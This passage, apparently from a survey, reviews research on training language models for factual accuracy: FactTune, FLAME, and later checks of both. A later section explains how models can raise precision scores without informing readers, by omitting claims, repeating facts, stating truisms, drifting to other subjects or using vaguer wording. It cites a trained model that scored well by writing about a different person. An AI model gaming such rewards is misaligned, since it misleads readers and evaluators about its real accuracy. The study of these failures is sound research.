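The claim counts matter more than the percentages here, because a model can learn from such pairs to write shorter answers, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn. Tian and colleagues describe no filter against this. But in all four comparisons, FactTune-FS produced more correct claims than the SFT model and 39% to 57% fewer incorrect ones. Its total number of claims stayed within about 11% of the SFT model's. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing wrong claims with right ones, at least as measured by FActScore.

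FactTune-MC learned to write less, at least in biographies. On Llama-1, its precision is slightly higher than FactTune-FS's, but it makes only 9.7 correct claims per biography, 28% fewer than the SFT model. F1@K, which also rewards detail, would rank FactTune-FS higher. With $K=20$, applying the formula to the average counts gives roughly 0.76 for FactTune-FS, 0.68 for the SFT model and 0.61 for FactTune-MC. On medical questions, FactTune-MC improved the counts of both correct and incorrect claims, though by less than FactTune-FS.

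The decoding methods helped less, and not in every case. ITI lowered Llama-1's precision on medical questions from 60.0% to 53.8%, and DoLa did not improve Llama-2. DoLa combined well with factuality tuning in three of four cases. For example, it raised the precision of Llama-1 FactTune-FS on medical questions from 74.6% to 78.5%, but reduced the number of correct claims per answer by one.

### The headline figures and the chat model

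The ICLR abstract reports that factuality tuning reduced the error rate by 53% for biographies and 50% for medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat. The preprint gave 58% and 40%. In the ICLR results, the error rate for medical questions fell from 38.1% to 19.1%, which matches the abstract, but the rate for biographies fell from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of only 47%.

Such figures also depend heavily on the baseline. Llama-1 FactTune-FS has 81.2% precision on biographies in both the preprint and the ICLR paper, but the SFT model has 56.8% in the preprint and 69.6% in the ICLR paper. FactTune-FS therefore cuts the error rate by 56% in the preprint and 38% in the ICLR paper.

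Comparing FactTune-FS with Llama-2-Chat also mixes the effect of factuality tuning with the effect of specialization, because Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant and the tuned model has learned to write only one kind of text. Tian and colleagues also tested what factuality tuning adds to an existing assistant. Tuning Llama-2-Chat with FActScore pairs raised its precision on biographies from 77.4% to 82.1%. Incorrect claims fell from 6.3 to 4.4 and correct ones from 21.4 to 20.0. On medical questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 66.7%, mostly because correct claims increased from 9.6 to 11.9. The error rate fell by 21% on biographies and 13% on medical questions, much less than in the headline figures.

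Some of the improvement carried over between subjects. Llama-2-Chat reached 79.6% on biographies after training only on medical pairs, and 63.5% on medical questions after training only on biographies. The gain on medical questions is only 1.6 points, and the tables give no confidence intervals, so it may be noise.

### Human ratings and GPT-4 error counts

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the results, so a model that had learned to exploit the metric's mistakes would also have looked better in the main results. They ran two checks for this. In the first, they hired people through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, and gave them responses from the Llama-1 models with the title of the relevant Wikipedia article. The participants counted the facts in each response and how many were wrong. The check covered 25 responses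 per model.

| Task and rater | SFT | FactTune-FS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical, human | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

For biographies, the human raters found as large an improvement as FActScore measured. This is good evidence that the model really became more accurate, even though FActScore's scores were about eight points too high for both models. In medicine, the gain in human ratings was only about two-thirds of the gain in FActScore. Some of that difference could be over-optimisation, but with so few responses it could also be chance. The sampled biographies were also not typical, since FactTune-FS scored 92.1% on them and 81.2% on the full test set. The preprint reports the same human ratings but different main results, so the raters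 may have read responses from earlier versions of the models.

For the second check, GPT-4 counted the errors in responses from the SFT, FactTune-FS and FactTune-MC models. Its average counts correlated strongly with FActScore's, and it also found fewer errors after tuning with FActScore. This comparison uses six averages, one for each of the three models on each of two tasks. It also uses the number of errors, which a model can reduce by writing less.

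Both checks make severe over-optimisation unlikely, which is all that the researchers claim for them. Neither one measures whether the responses were still useful.

### Changes in style

Factuality tuning also changed how the models write. In the preprint, Tian and colleagues describe the tuned models' sentences as simpler and more direct, with fewer casual phrases and less storytelling. GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS as less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 samples and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 samples.

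The ICLR version replaces this test with a fluency test, in which GPT-4 compared each method's text with the SFT model's on 100 samples. It rated FactTune-EC more fluent than the SFT model 80% of the time and FactTune-MC 75%, but FactTune-FS, which had the best factual record, only 33%.

In the published examples, the SFT model's biography of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani gives his birthplace as Mumbai. The FactTune-FS version correctly gives Aden, in Yemen, but mentions his net worth before his birth. The SFT biography of the film-maker Greta Gerwig falsely states that she attended the San Francisco Art Institute. The FactTune-FS version leaves out her education, names the films *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice, and still wrongly credits her with an Oscar nomination for acting in *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not appear in. Precision can therefore rise because the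 model corrects a claim or because it drops the subject, and FActScore does not distinguish between the two.

### Re-runs and untested questions

Later researchers had mixed results with the method. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using training questions that did not include the paper's biography test. Precision on biographies rose from 30.3% to 38.0% because incorrect claims fell from 31.6 to 24.0 per response, while correct claims fell only from 16.8 to 15.9. On new questions of the kind used in training, FActScore precision rose only from 19.4% to 22.7%, and the model made more correct and more incorrect claims.

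Zhang and colleagues re-ran FactTune-MC and found almost no gain for Llama-1 7B, whose FActScore went from 30.7% to 30.9%. Correct claims rose from 7.7 to 11.0, but incorrect ones rose from 16.9 to 21.3. Llama-2 7B improved from 40.5% to 42.7%, again with more claims of both kinds. Zhang and colleagues suggest they may have used too few training prompts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduces five later methods but not FactTune-MC.

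The largest gap in the original study is that it did not test general instruction-following. Every test asked for a biography or a medical answer, the two kinds of text in the training data. Tian and colleagues report no win rate on ordinary requests such as planning a trip or explaining code, so their results do not show whether the tuned models remained good assistants. They also did not measure factual recall, so the added correct claims may be minor details. All the models had seven billion parameters, and all the subjects had Wikipedia pages, so the results may not extend to larger models or obscure subjects.

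Tian and colleagues leave open how best to combine factuality rankings with the usual rewards for helpfulness. Lin, Gao and colleagues later found in *FLAME* that a model trained only on factuality pairs follows instructions less well than one trained on instruction-following pairs.

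## Combining factuality pairs with instruction-following pairs (2024)

General assistants have to be accurate and follow instructions, but the preference pairs that teach instruction-following tend to favour long, detailed answers, which leave more room for mistakes. FLAME, a method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, trains a model on instruction-following pairs and factuality pairs together. Lin and colleagues released it as a preprint in May 2024 and presented it that December at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The main figures are the same in both versions, but the conference paper adds some standard benchmarks and interprets one experiment differently.

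### A pilot with retrieved documents

One way to get accurate examples for factuality training is to let the model look things up while it writes them. Lin and colleagues tried this on biographies with Llama-2 7B. For each of 495 people, the pretrained model wrote ten biographies from memory and ten more with Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned models on one set or the other. They also built two sets of DPO pairs. One followed the FactTune recipe, using FActScore to rank the biographies written from memory. In the other, the preferred biography was always written with the passages and the rejected one from memory. They tested the trained models, without documents, on the 183 people from the original FActScore study.

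| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own samples ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, documents preferred to memory | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

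The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, but they made worse training data. The difference was only 2.2 points after SFT, which could be noise, but it was 18 points after DPO. The model that learned to prefer document-assisted biographies made 47% more wrong claims than the corresponding SFT model, and slightly fewer correct ones.

Gu and colleagues saw the same failure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and their own variant of DPO. Training the model on its own samples raised its FActScore on their test questions from 19.4% to 25.6%, while giving it documents for only the preferred answers lowered the score to 16.2%. The second model also wrote about 41 claims per answer, compared with 24.

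### Training on facts the model does not know

Lin and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages contained facts the model had not learned in pretraining. A model cannot learn thousands of obscure facts from a short round of fine-tuning, but it can learn to write as if it knew them. Lin and colleagues did not check which facts the model knew, so most of the support for this explanation comes from other studies.

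Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, short factual questions, such as who founded a company, many times each. They counted a question as unknown if the model never answered it correctly, whether in its most likely answers or in randomly sampled ones. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, and tested it on new questions.

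The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown questions made almost no difference, but keeping them reduced accuracy when training continued. A model trained only on unknown questions got 37.5% of the test questions right at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. It also became worse at using what it already knew, with accuracy falling from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had reliably answered.

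A simple regression describes the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. Learning unknown examples equal to a tenth of the dataset therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, by about a third as much, on types of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning the locations of obscure places can make a model less accurate about who founded a company. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers in the unknown examples with "I don't know", the model attempted fewer than 60% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it.

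Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model fine-tuned on questions it cannot answer can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It would then give that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question. They tested this on Llama-2 7B with multiple-choice questions, making B or C the correct label for every unfamiliar training question. On new questions, the model still chose the right letter when the subject was familiar, but its answers approached an even split between B and C as the subject became less familiar. In a similar test with trivia questions, the model learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions only when the training data had attached that reply to unfamiliar questions, and not when the same number of "I don't know" labels were attached to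 random questions.

By this account, a model trained on detailed biographies of people it barely knows will write equally detailed biographies of other obscure people and make up the details. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives evidence for another, cruder mechanism. After a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more likely to appear in its answers to unrelated questions.

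The same problem affects models that score answers. Kang and colleagues wanted to train a model with reinforcement learning on claim scores, with +2 for each correct claim and −3 for each wrong one. Under this reward, an extra claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. FActScore was too slow to run during training, so they trained reward models to imitate it. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's biographies greatly overrated biographies of obscure people, because its training data gave high scores to facts it could not assess. A reward model trained on Llama-2 7B's own biographies did not, since Llama's biographies of obscure people were mostly wrong and had low scores. The share of true claims in the final model's biographies was 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second, compared with 47% after SFT alone. For film and book plots, the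 shares were 54%, 80% and 45%, in the same order.

Unfamiliar facts probably do not explain the whole pilot result. Gekhman and colleagues studied one model and short answers, and they did not test DPO. In their experiments the harm appeared after many passes through the data, whereas Lin and colleagues fine-tuned for only about three. Gu and colleagues also trained Llama on pairs in which another model, InternLM2, had written both answers. These answers must have included facts that Llama did not know, yet its FActScore rose slightly, to 21.3%. The failures that Lin and Gu and their colleagues reported came from pairs whose two answers were written under different prompts, and Gu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is the cause. If only the preferred answers were written with access to documents, DPO may teach the model to state specifics confidently even when it has no documents.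 Either explanation is a reason to take both answers from the model itself, under the same prompt.

### Two rewards and two sets of pairs

FLAME applies this advice to a general assistant based on Llama-2 70B. The baseline is self-rewarding, a recipe that needs no stronger model as a judge. Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 instructions with human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. This SFT model then wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and graded each answer from 1 to 5, averaging three attempts. The highest- and lowest-graded answers to each instruction formed a preference pair.

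FLAME adds a step in which the SFT model classifies each instruction by whether answering it requires "factual knowledge from Wikipedia". A request for a brief history of coffee counts as fact-based, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 original instructions as fact-based. Some of these are odd choices, such as a request to solve a cubic equation, which Wikipedia would not help to check.

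The fact-based instructions then get different treatment at both stages of training:

- In fine-tuning, the pretrained model's own answers replace the human ones, which may contain facts it does not know. The model writes ten answers to each instruction, with five similar instructions and their human answers in the prompt as examples. The other instructions keep their human answers.
- In preference training, a second reward measures factual precision. One small Llama model splits each answer into claims and another checks them against ten Wikipedia passages. The most and least precise of the four answers become a factuality pair, in addition to the instruction-following pair.

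A factuality pair has to pass one more test. If $y_{\text{true}}$ is the more precise answer, $y_{\text{false}}$ the less precise one and $r_{\text{IF}}$ the instruction-following grade, Lin and colleagues keep the pair only when

$$|\,r_{\text{IF}}(y_{\text{true}})-r_{\text{IF}}(y_{\text{false}})\,|\le 0.5$$

Each grade is the average of three scores, so if the grading model awards only whole points, the two answers' grades can differ by at most a third of a point. The rule stops the factuality pairs from teaching the model being trained to prefer an unhelpful answer because it is accurate.

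Adding the two scores together would produce different pairs. Suppose the model writes four answers to a fact-based instruction, and the sum is the grade plus five times the precision, the weighting that Lin and colleagues tried in a later experiment:

| Answer | Instruction-following grade | Factual precision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 0.50 | 7.2 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.40 | 6.0 |
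| D | 2.3 | 0.60 | 5.3 |

The sum produces one pair, B over D. Most of the difference between them comes from the grade, so the pair carries little information about accuracy. FLAME produces two pairs. The instruction-following pair is A over D, even though D is more precise. The factuality pair is B over C. B and C have the same grade, so precision is the only measured difference between them. If A's precision had been 0.30, the factuality pair would have been B over A. Their grades differ by 0.7, so the filter would have removed the pair and left this instruction with no factuality pair.

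Keeping the sets separate also lets the researchers choose how much weight each one gets. The final model's training data had 18,603 instruction-following pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs, but training drew from the two sets equally often. Over 500 steps of 64 pairs, it covered the factuality pairs almost four times and the instruction-following pairs slightly less than once.

The factuality reward is fairly noisy. When Lin and colleagues used it to rank answers by number of errors, the rank correlation with human annotations (Kendall's tau) was 0.34. Ignoring ties, that means it put about two in three pairs of answers in the right order. Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims reduced the correlation to 0.25. The checker also searches Wikipedia using the instruction rather than the claim, so it can miss evidence for a minor detail.

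### The trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness

The table below shows the main results for Llama-2 70B. GPT-4 Turbo judged the win rates on AlpacaEval, which compare each model with a baseline trained on instruction-following pairs after ordinary SFT. The baseline therefore scores 50%. The last column shows precision on Alpaca Fact, the 241 AlpacaEval instructions that the SFT model classified as fact-based.

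| Training | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct / wrong claims | Alpaca Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT only | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% |
| + instruction pairs | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% |
| + factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2% |
| + both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0% |
| Factuality-aware SFT only | 29.1% | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4% |
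| + instruction pairs | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9% |
| + both (FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% |

Instruction-following pairs made the model much more helpful, but they also made its biographies longer and less accurate, adding 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones per biography. Factuality pairs alone made biographies shorter and more accurate. They still improved the win rate over SFT, but by much less, which is evidence that training only for accuracy limits gains in helpfulness. Part of this gap may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers, since this model's answers on AlpacaEval were 21% shorter than those of the model trained on instruction-following pairs.

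Training on both sets kept the win rate at about 50% and recovered roughly half of the difference in biography precision. Starting from factuality-aware SFT added another three points. The full method raised biography precision from 42.3% with the standard recipe to 47.9%. Wrong claims fell by 19% and correct claims rose by 5%, so the gain did not come only from making fewer claims.

The factuality pairs' share of the gain depends on the task. On biographies, they add 2.6 points after ordinary SFT but only 1.6 after factuality-aware SFT. Most of the improvement on biographies therefore comes from replacing human answers with the model's own in the fine-tuning data, not from claim scores. On the broader Alpaca Fact questions, the pairs add 3.4 points after ordinary SFT and 4.8 after factuality-aware SFT, and the fine-tuning change adds less.

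The improvement is also modest in absolute terms, and FLAME only partly prevents the loss of precision caused by ordinary training. More than half of the claims in its biographies are still unsupported. The pretrained model, with a few example biographies in its prompt, had a precision of 53.1%, higher than any of the trained models, although it made only 15.3 correct claims per biography. Even in FLAME, preference training lowered the model's biography precision from the 49.5% it had after SFT.

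In the published examples, FLAME often writes less about obscure subjects. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model produced ten numbered statements, many of them wrong, including details of two marriages. FLAME's biography says only that she married twice and had two children, though it still misdates the film *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964 instead of 1969. For a well-known Korean actor, both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. This pattern is close to what Kang and colleagues recommend, which is for a model to give less detail about less familiar subjects.

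### Changing how the pairs are built

Lin and colleagues also tested variations of the preference data, all starting from ordinary SFT.

| Factuality pairs | Win rate | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least precise answers (standard) | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| Every pair of answers at least 0.2 apart in precision | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Highest and lowest summed score | 50.1% | 45.1% |
| No prompt classifier | 46.8% | 46.8% |
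| Only sentences classed as factual count towards precision | 51.3% | 42.9% |

The summed score produced 6,340 pairs, nearly twice as many as the standard method's 3,315, but the results were almost the same. The differences of 1.6 points in win rate and 0.2 points in precision are within the range of chance. In the preprint, Lin and colleagues treat this as a slight loss of helpfulness for no clear gain in accuracy. In the conference version, they add that a single combined reward could improve both qualities and would be easier to use in reinforcement learning. The experiment is a weak test of either view, because the summed score seems to have replaced only the factuality score, while the instruction-following pairs stayed in the training data. They did not report a model trained on summed scores alone. The results support using both rewards but do not show that keeping them separate is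 better than adding them.

Removing the prompt classifier had a larger effect. The model then learned from factuality pairs for every kind of instruction, including requests for stories and opinions. Its win rate fell by 4.9 points and its biography precision rose by almost two points, and it made fewer correct and fewer wrong claims. This makes sense because checking a story about a pig on the moon against Wikipedia rewards the version that invents least. The classifier also helped in fine-tuning. Without it, the model trained on a mix of human and model answers for all instructions, and both its win rate and precision were lower.

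Classifying individual sentences, to exclude openings such as "Of course" that contain nothing to check, removed nearly all the benefit of the factuality pairs. Precision dropped to 42.9%, about the same as with instruction-following pairs alone, and wrong claims rose from 30.3 to 36.8 per biography. The sentence classifier made too many mistakes. For example, it labeled "It was succeeded by the Commodore 128" as not a factual statement. A false statement that the classifier excludes does not lower an answer's score, so the reward no longer discourages it.

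### How strong is the evidence for no loss of helpfulness?

Lin and colleagues conclude that FLAME improves accuracy without sacrificing instruction-following. The win rate of 51.2% makes a large loss in instruction-following unlikely for the model they trained, but a small one is still possible. With 805 prompts, sampling error alone gives a range of about 48% to 55%. They report no error bars and consider win rates unsuitable for significance tests, although one can estimate the uncertainty as for any other proportion. The range also excludes variation between training runs, which they did not measure.

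FLAME changes the training mainly for fact-based instructions, which make up 30% of AlpacaEval. A five-point drop in win rate on those alone would lower the overall win rate by only 1.5 points. Lin and colleagues do not report a separate win rate for these instructions, so a loss on them could have gone unnoticed.

Scores on the other benchmarks were close to those of the standard recipe. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 69.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 59.3% to 58.2% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, also barely changed. These tests have short answers, so they measure general ability more than the helpfulness of a long response.

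All the results also come from one model family and one way of teaching instruction-following. Meta's chat version of Llama-2 70B won 66.2% of comparisons against the standard model but had a biography precision of only 33.2%. FLAME may be harder to combine with such extensive training, and Lin and colleagues say they do not know whether a trade-off would return at that scale. As in the FactTune study, the training reward and the accuracy test are closely related, since both use Llama-based verifiers and Wikipedia. No humans evaluated the final models, and Lin and colleagues describe the risk of reward hacking as unknown.

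In 2026, researchers independently retrained four of the Llama-2 70B models for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found a smaller gain in accuracy and a clear loss of helpfulness. FLAME scored 54.2% on biographies, against 51.6% for the standard recipe, but its win rate was only 37.7%, or 38.6% after a correction for length. The loss began before preference training, since factuality-aware SFT alone won 19.3% of comparisons, compared with 26.1% for ordinary SFT.

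For the retraining, the researchers used substitute reward models because Lin and colleagues had not released theirs, and a newer judge because the original was no longer available. They also left the 1,630 grading examples out of the factuality-aware fine-tuning, which may have weakened the model from the start. With only one run of each version, there is no way to tell how much of the 13-point difference in win rate comes from these changes and how much from the method itself.

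## Ways to raise the score without informing the reader (2024)

Lin and colleagues filtered their factuality pairs so that an unhelpful answer could not win just because it was accurate. Without such a safeguard, a model can raise its factual precision without answering questions any better, most easily by saying less.

### Leaving out uncertain claims

Suppose a model could make five claims about a person, whose probabilities of being true are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the checker makes no mistakes. A response's expected precision is then the average of the probabilities of the claims it includes, and its expected number of true claims is their sum.

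| Claims stated | Expected precision | Expected true claims |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First two | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| First three | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| First four | 0.81 | 3.25 |
| All five | 0.73 | 3.65 |

The pattern holds for any set of claims. If a response has $n$ claims with an average probability of $m$, adding a claim with probability $p$ changes the expected precision to

$$\frac{nm+p}{n+1}=m+\frac{p-m}{n+1}$$

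Adding a claim raises expected precision only if its probability of being true, $p$, is above the average for the other claims, $m$. A claim that is less certain than all the others therefore can never raise it.

The effect on preference pairs is stronger than the averages suggest. Suppose each pair contains the one-claim response and the five-claim response, and the claims are true or false independently. The short response has higher precision in 79% of pairs, the long one does in 5%, and the rest are ties. If ties are dropped, as they were by Tian and colleagues, 94% of the remaining pairs would train the model to prefer the short response, although the long one contains almost four times as many true claims on average.

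Real models with similar precision can also differ greatly in how much correct information they give the reader. Min and colleagues found that two early open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40% on biographies. Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46, so Vicuna gave readers more than twice as many supported claims.

Leaving out a doubtful claim is often right. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains models to do this on request, using examples that omit only as much low-confidence content as needed to reach the requested accuracy. A reward based on precision alone doesn't limit how much a model leaves out. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its models commonly learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers.

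The FActScore software applies a length factor that lowers the score of responses with fewer than ten claims. This reverses the ranking in the example, because the five-claim response gets 0.27 and the one-claim response gets close to 0. But a model can reach ten claims without adding any information.

### Repetition, truisms, new subjects and vague wording

A model can raise its score by repeating a fact in new words. "Adil Rami plays football", "Adil Rami is a professional footballer" and "Adil Rami's profession is football" count as three claims. If the model in the example states its safest claim in ten ways, its expected precision is still 0.95 and the length penalty no longer applies. Scores that reward detail have the same weakness. With $K=10$, the ten versions have an expected F1@K of 0.95, while the five different claims get 0.49. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*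 examines a biography in which the checker gave credit for two claims that differed only in calling the subject "a community leader" and "an community leader".

A model can also state the obvious, for example that the subject of a biography is a person or has some achievements. Such claims are almost certainly true, so adding five of them to the five-claim response would raise its expected precision from 0.73 to about 0.87 without telling the reader anything new.

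A third option is to switch to a subject the model has more information about. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a model, trained on claim scores, that had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez. Its response said so, but then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones, such as Gertrude Jekyll. It scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward, where the maximum is just under 1. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. This training run left out the reward for relevance, but the paper also reports true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers from its other models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw signs of the same drift when they used precision as a live reward. Changing the subject works best when the checker searches the whole web. The FActScore software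 looks only at the named person's Wikipedia page, where it would find little support for claims about other people.

The last way to raise the score is to make claims vaguer. If a precise claim implies a vaguer one, the vaguer claim is at least as likely to be true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses this deliberately to express uncertainty honestly. In one example, a model asked when Brexit happened usually answers 2020 but sometimes 2016 or 2019, and "between 2016 and 2020" would cover all three. The paper treats a refusal as the extreme case, a statement so vague that it rules nothing out. With less precise answers, a seven-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a set of hard factual questions, under grading that did not penalise generality. FActScore does not penalise it either, since its verifier only decides whether a claim is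 true.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, measured how much detail is lost this way. A program went through GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts and kept each claim, made it less specific or dropped it, depending on how well the evidence seemed to support it. Precision rose from 92.3% to 98.7%. Counting an original claim as 1, a vaguer version as 0.6 and a dropped claim as 0, the average was 0.94. A stricter version of the program reached 99.3% precision, but the average fell to 0.86. Their totals imply that it made about 2,100 of the 11,705 claims vaguer, compared with about 260 for the first version. Precision alone would rank the stricter version higher. But most of the gain in precision did not depend on vague wording, since only dropping doubtful claims gave 98.8%.

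### Core: counting only distinct and informative claims

*Core*, a 2024 preprint that appeared in the Findings of ACL 2025, tests the first two tricks and proposes a filter against them. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about Adil Rami, a French footballer. An ordinary biography had a precision of 81.5%. When the model was asked instead to state something obviously true and easy to verify, and to repeat it several times in different words, it scored 100%.

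The researchers then wrote a few uninformative and repetitive biographies by hand and had Mistral 7B, an open instruction-following model, imitate them for many more people. They fine-tuned Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on the results, so that both models produced this kind of text when given an ordinary request for a biography. The table gives their precision on 112 test subjects.

| Model | FActScore | With Core |
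|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mistral | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative Mistral | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive Mistral | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| Uninformative GPT-2 | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| Repetitive GPT-2 | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, the uninformative GPT-2 scores 28 points higher than the ordinary Mistral. Repetition works less well for GPT-2, probably because a model must produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it. The researchers trained the models directly to write in these ways and never used the score as a reward. The experiment shows which texts the metric overrates, but not how quickly a model would learn to produce them if it were rewarded for the score.

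Core works between the splitting step and the checking step. It gives each claim $i$ a weight $w_i$ and chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight:

$$\max_x \sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad x_i\in\{0,1\},\qquad x_i+x_j\le 1\ \text{ if one of claims } i,j \text{ implies the other}$$

Here $x_i=1$ means Core keeps claim $i$. The last condition removes repetition by letting Core keep only one of two claims when either implies the other. Another condition requires a minimum share of the kept claims to follow from the text they came from.

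The weight measures how surprising a claim is:

$$w(c)=\min_{h\in H}\,-\log p(c\mid h)$$

$H$ is a list of statements that fit almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X is famous". A language model fine-tuned for the purpose estimates $p(c\mid h)$, the probability of the claim given each statement. The weight is 0.11 when the highest of these probabilities is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Core also subtracts a small amount from the weights, which makes the weights of truisms negative, and it removes those claims. The verifier then checks the remaining claims, and the score is the share it accepts.

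In one illustration, a short text about Rami yields nine claims. Eight are true but mostly repeat that he plays football, and the ninth wrongly calls him a centre-forward. Core keeps four of the nine, including the false one, so precision falls from 89% to 75%.

Another test checked whether padding could hide errors. The researchers took the supported claims from Mistral's ordinary biographies, made about half of them false and merged them into new texts. The FActScore was 54.0% for the original biographies and 47.7% for the corrupted ones. Adding six sentences from the uninformative model raised the corrupted texts' score to 54.2%, slightly above the originals, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%. With Core, the corrupted texts scored between 41% and 42% however much padding they had, well below the originals' 49.6%.

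The filter had similar effects with SAFE, the web-search checker, and on texts about places, culture and medicine. VeriScore was already harder to inflate because it extracts only verifiable claims. On texts about places, the uninformative Mistral scored 67.4% on VeriScore, against 78.7% for the ordinary model. But repetition did not lower the score, which was 78.9% for the repetitive model.

Core's performance on ordinary text is less clear. Core lowered the ordinary Mistral's score on medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, which could reflect real repetition or mistakes by the filter. One annotator rated 40 ordinary texts for repetition and triviality. The ratings were only slightly higher for texts from which Core had removed many claims (2.85 against 2.80 for repetition, and 1.70 against 1.50 for triviality). These differences are too small to show that the filter removes the right claims.

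Core also does not solve the problem in the five-claim example. If all five claims are distinct and informative, it keeps them all, and the one-claim response still has the highest expected precision. Vague claims can also be selected, and they then count as much as precise ones because the weights affect only which claims Core selects.

### True claims in a misleading order

Checking claims separately can also miss falsehoods that arise from how the claims are combined. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike is violent, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If a summary puts Amy's outing with John first, the outing seems to have caused the violence, even though every event in the summary happened.

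The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o mini then wrote a smooth narrative in the new order, presenting each event as happening after the one before. Each summary has four such versions, with the order of events ranging from nearly reversed to almost unchanged. People who checked 200 of them found that, at each level of shuffling, at least 98% kept the events intact and at least 96% changed the meaning.

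The test measures how often a scoring method scores an accurate summary above a misleading one, so random guessing would get 50%. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier, got 50.5%. The same model got 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, so splitting the text into claims discarded information that the model could partly use.

Zheng and colleagues propose a score that also checks the order of events:

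$$\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

$S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of supported event claims and supported descriptive claims, $\alpha$ is the proportion of claims that describe events, and $S_{EO}$ is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A text that contains only supported event claims but has 60% of its event pairs reversed scores 0.4 instead of 1. This method got 65.3% on the benchmark, much better than FActScore but barely better than asking the model about the whole text. It got only 57.9% on the versions with the fewest changes.

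Training is less likely to produce a misleading order than repetition or brevity, because a misleading order does not raise precision, though the reward does not penalize it either. MontageLie uses stories, where order matters more than in a list of facts, and a language model wrote all the misleading versions.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes how a text can score well by combining facts about different people with the same name. Under FActScore's original definition, a claim counts as supported if any Wikipedia page supports it. A biography that gives one person's birthplace and another's career could therefore score 100%.

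### True claims missing from the reference corpus

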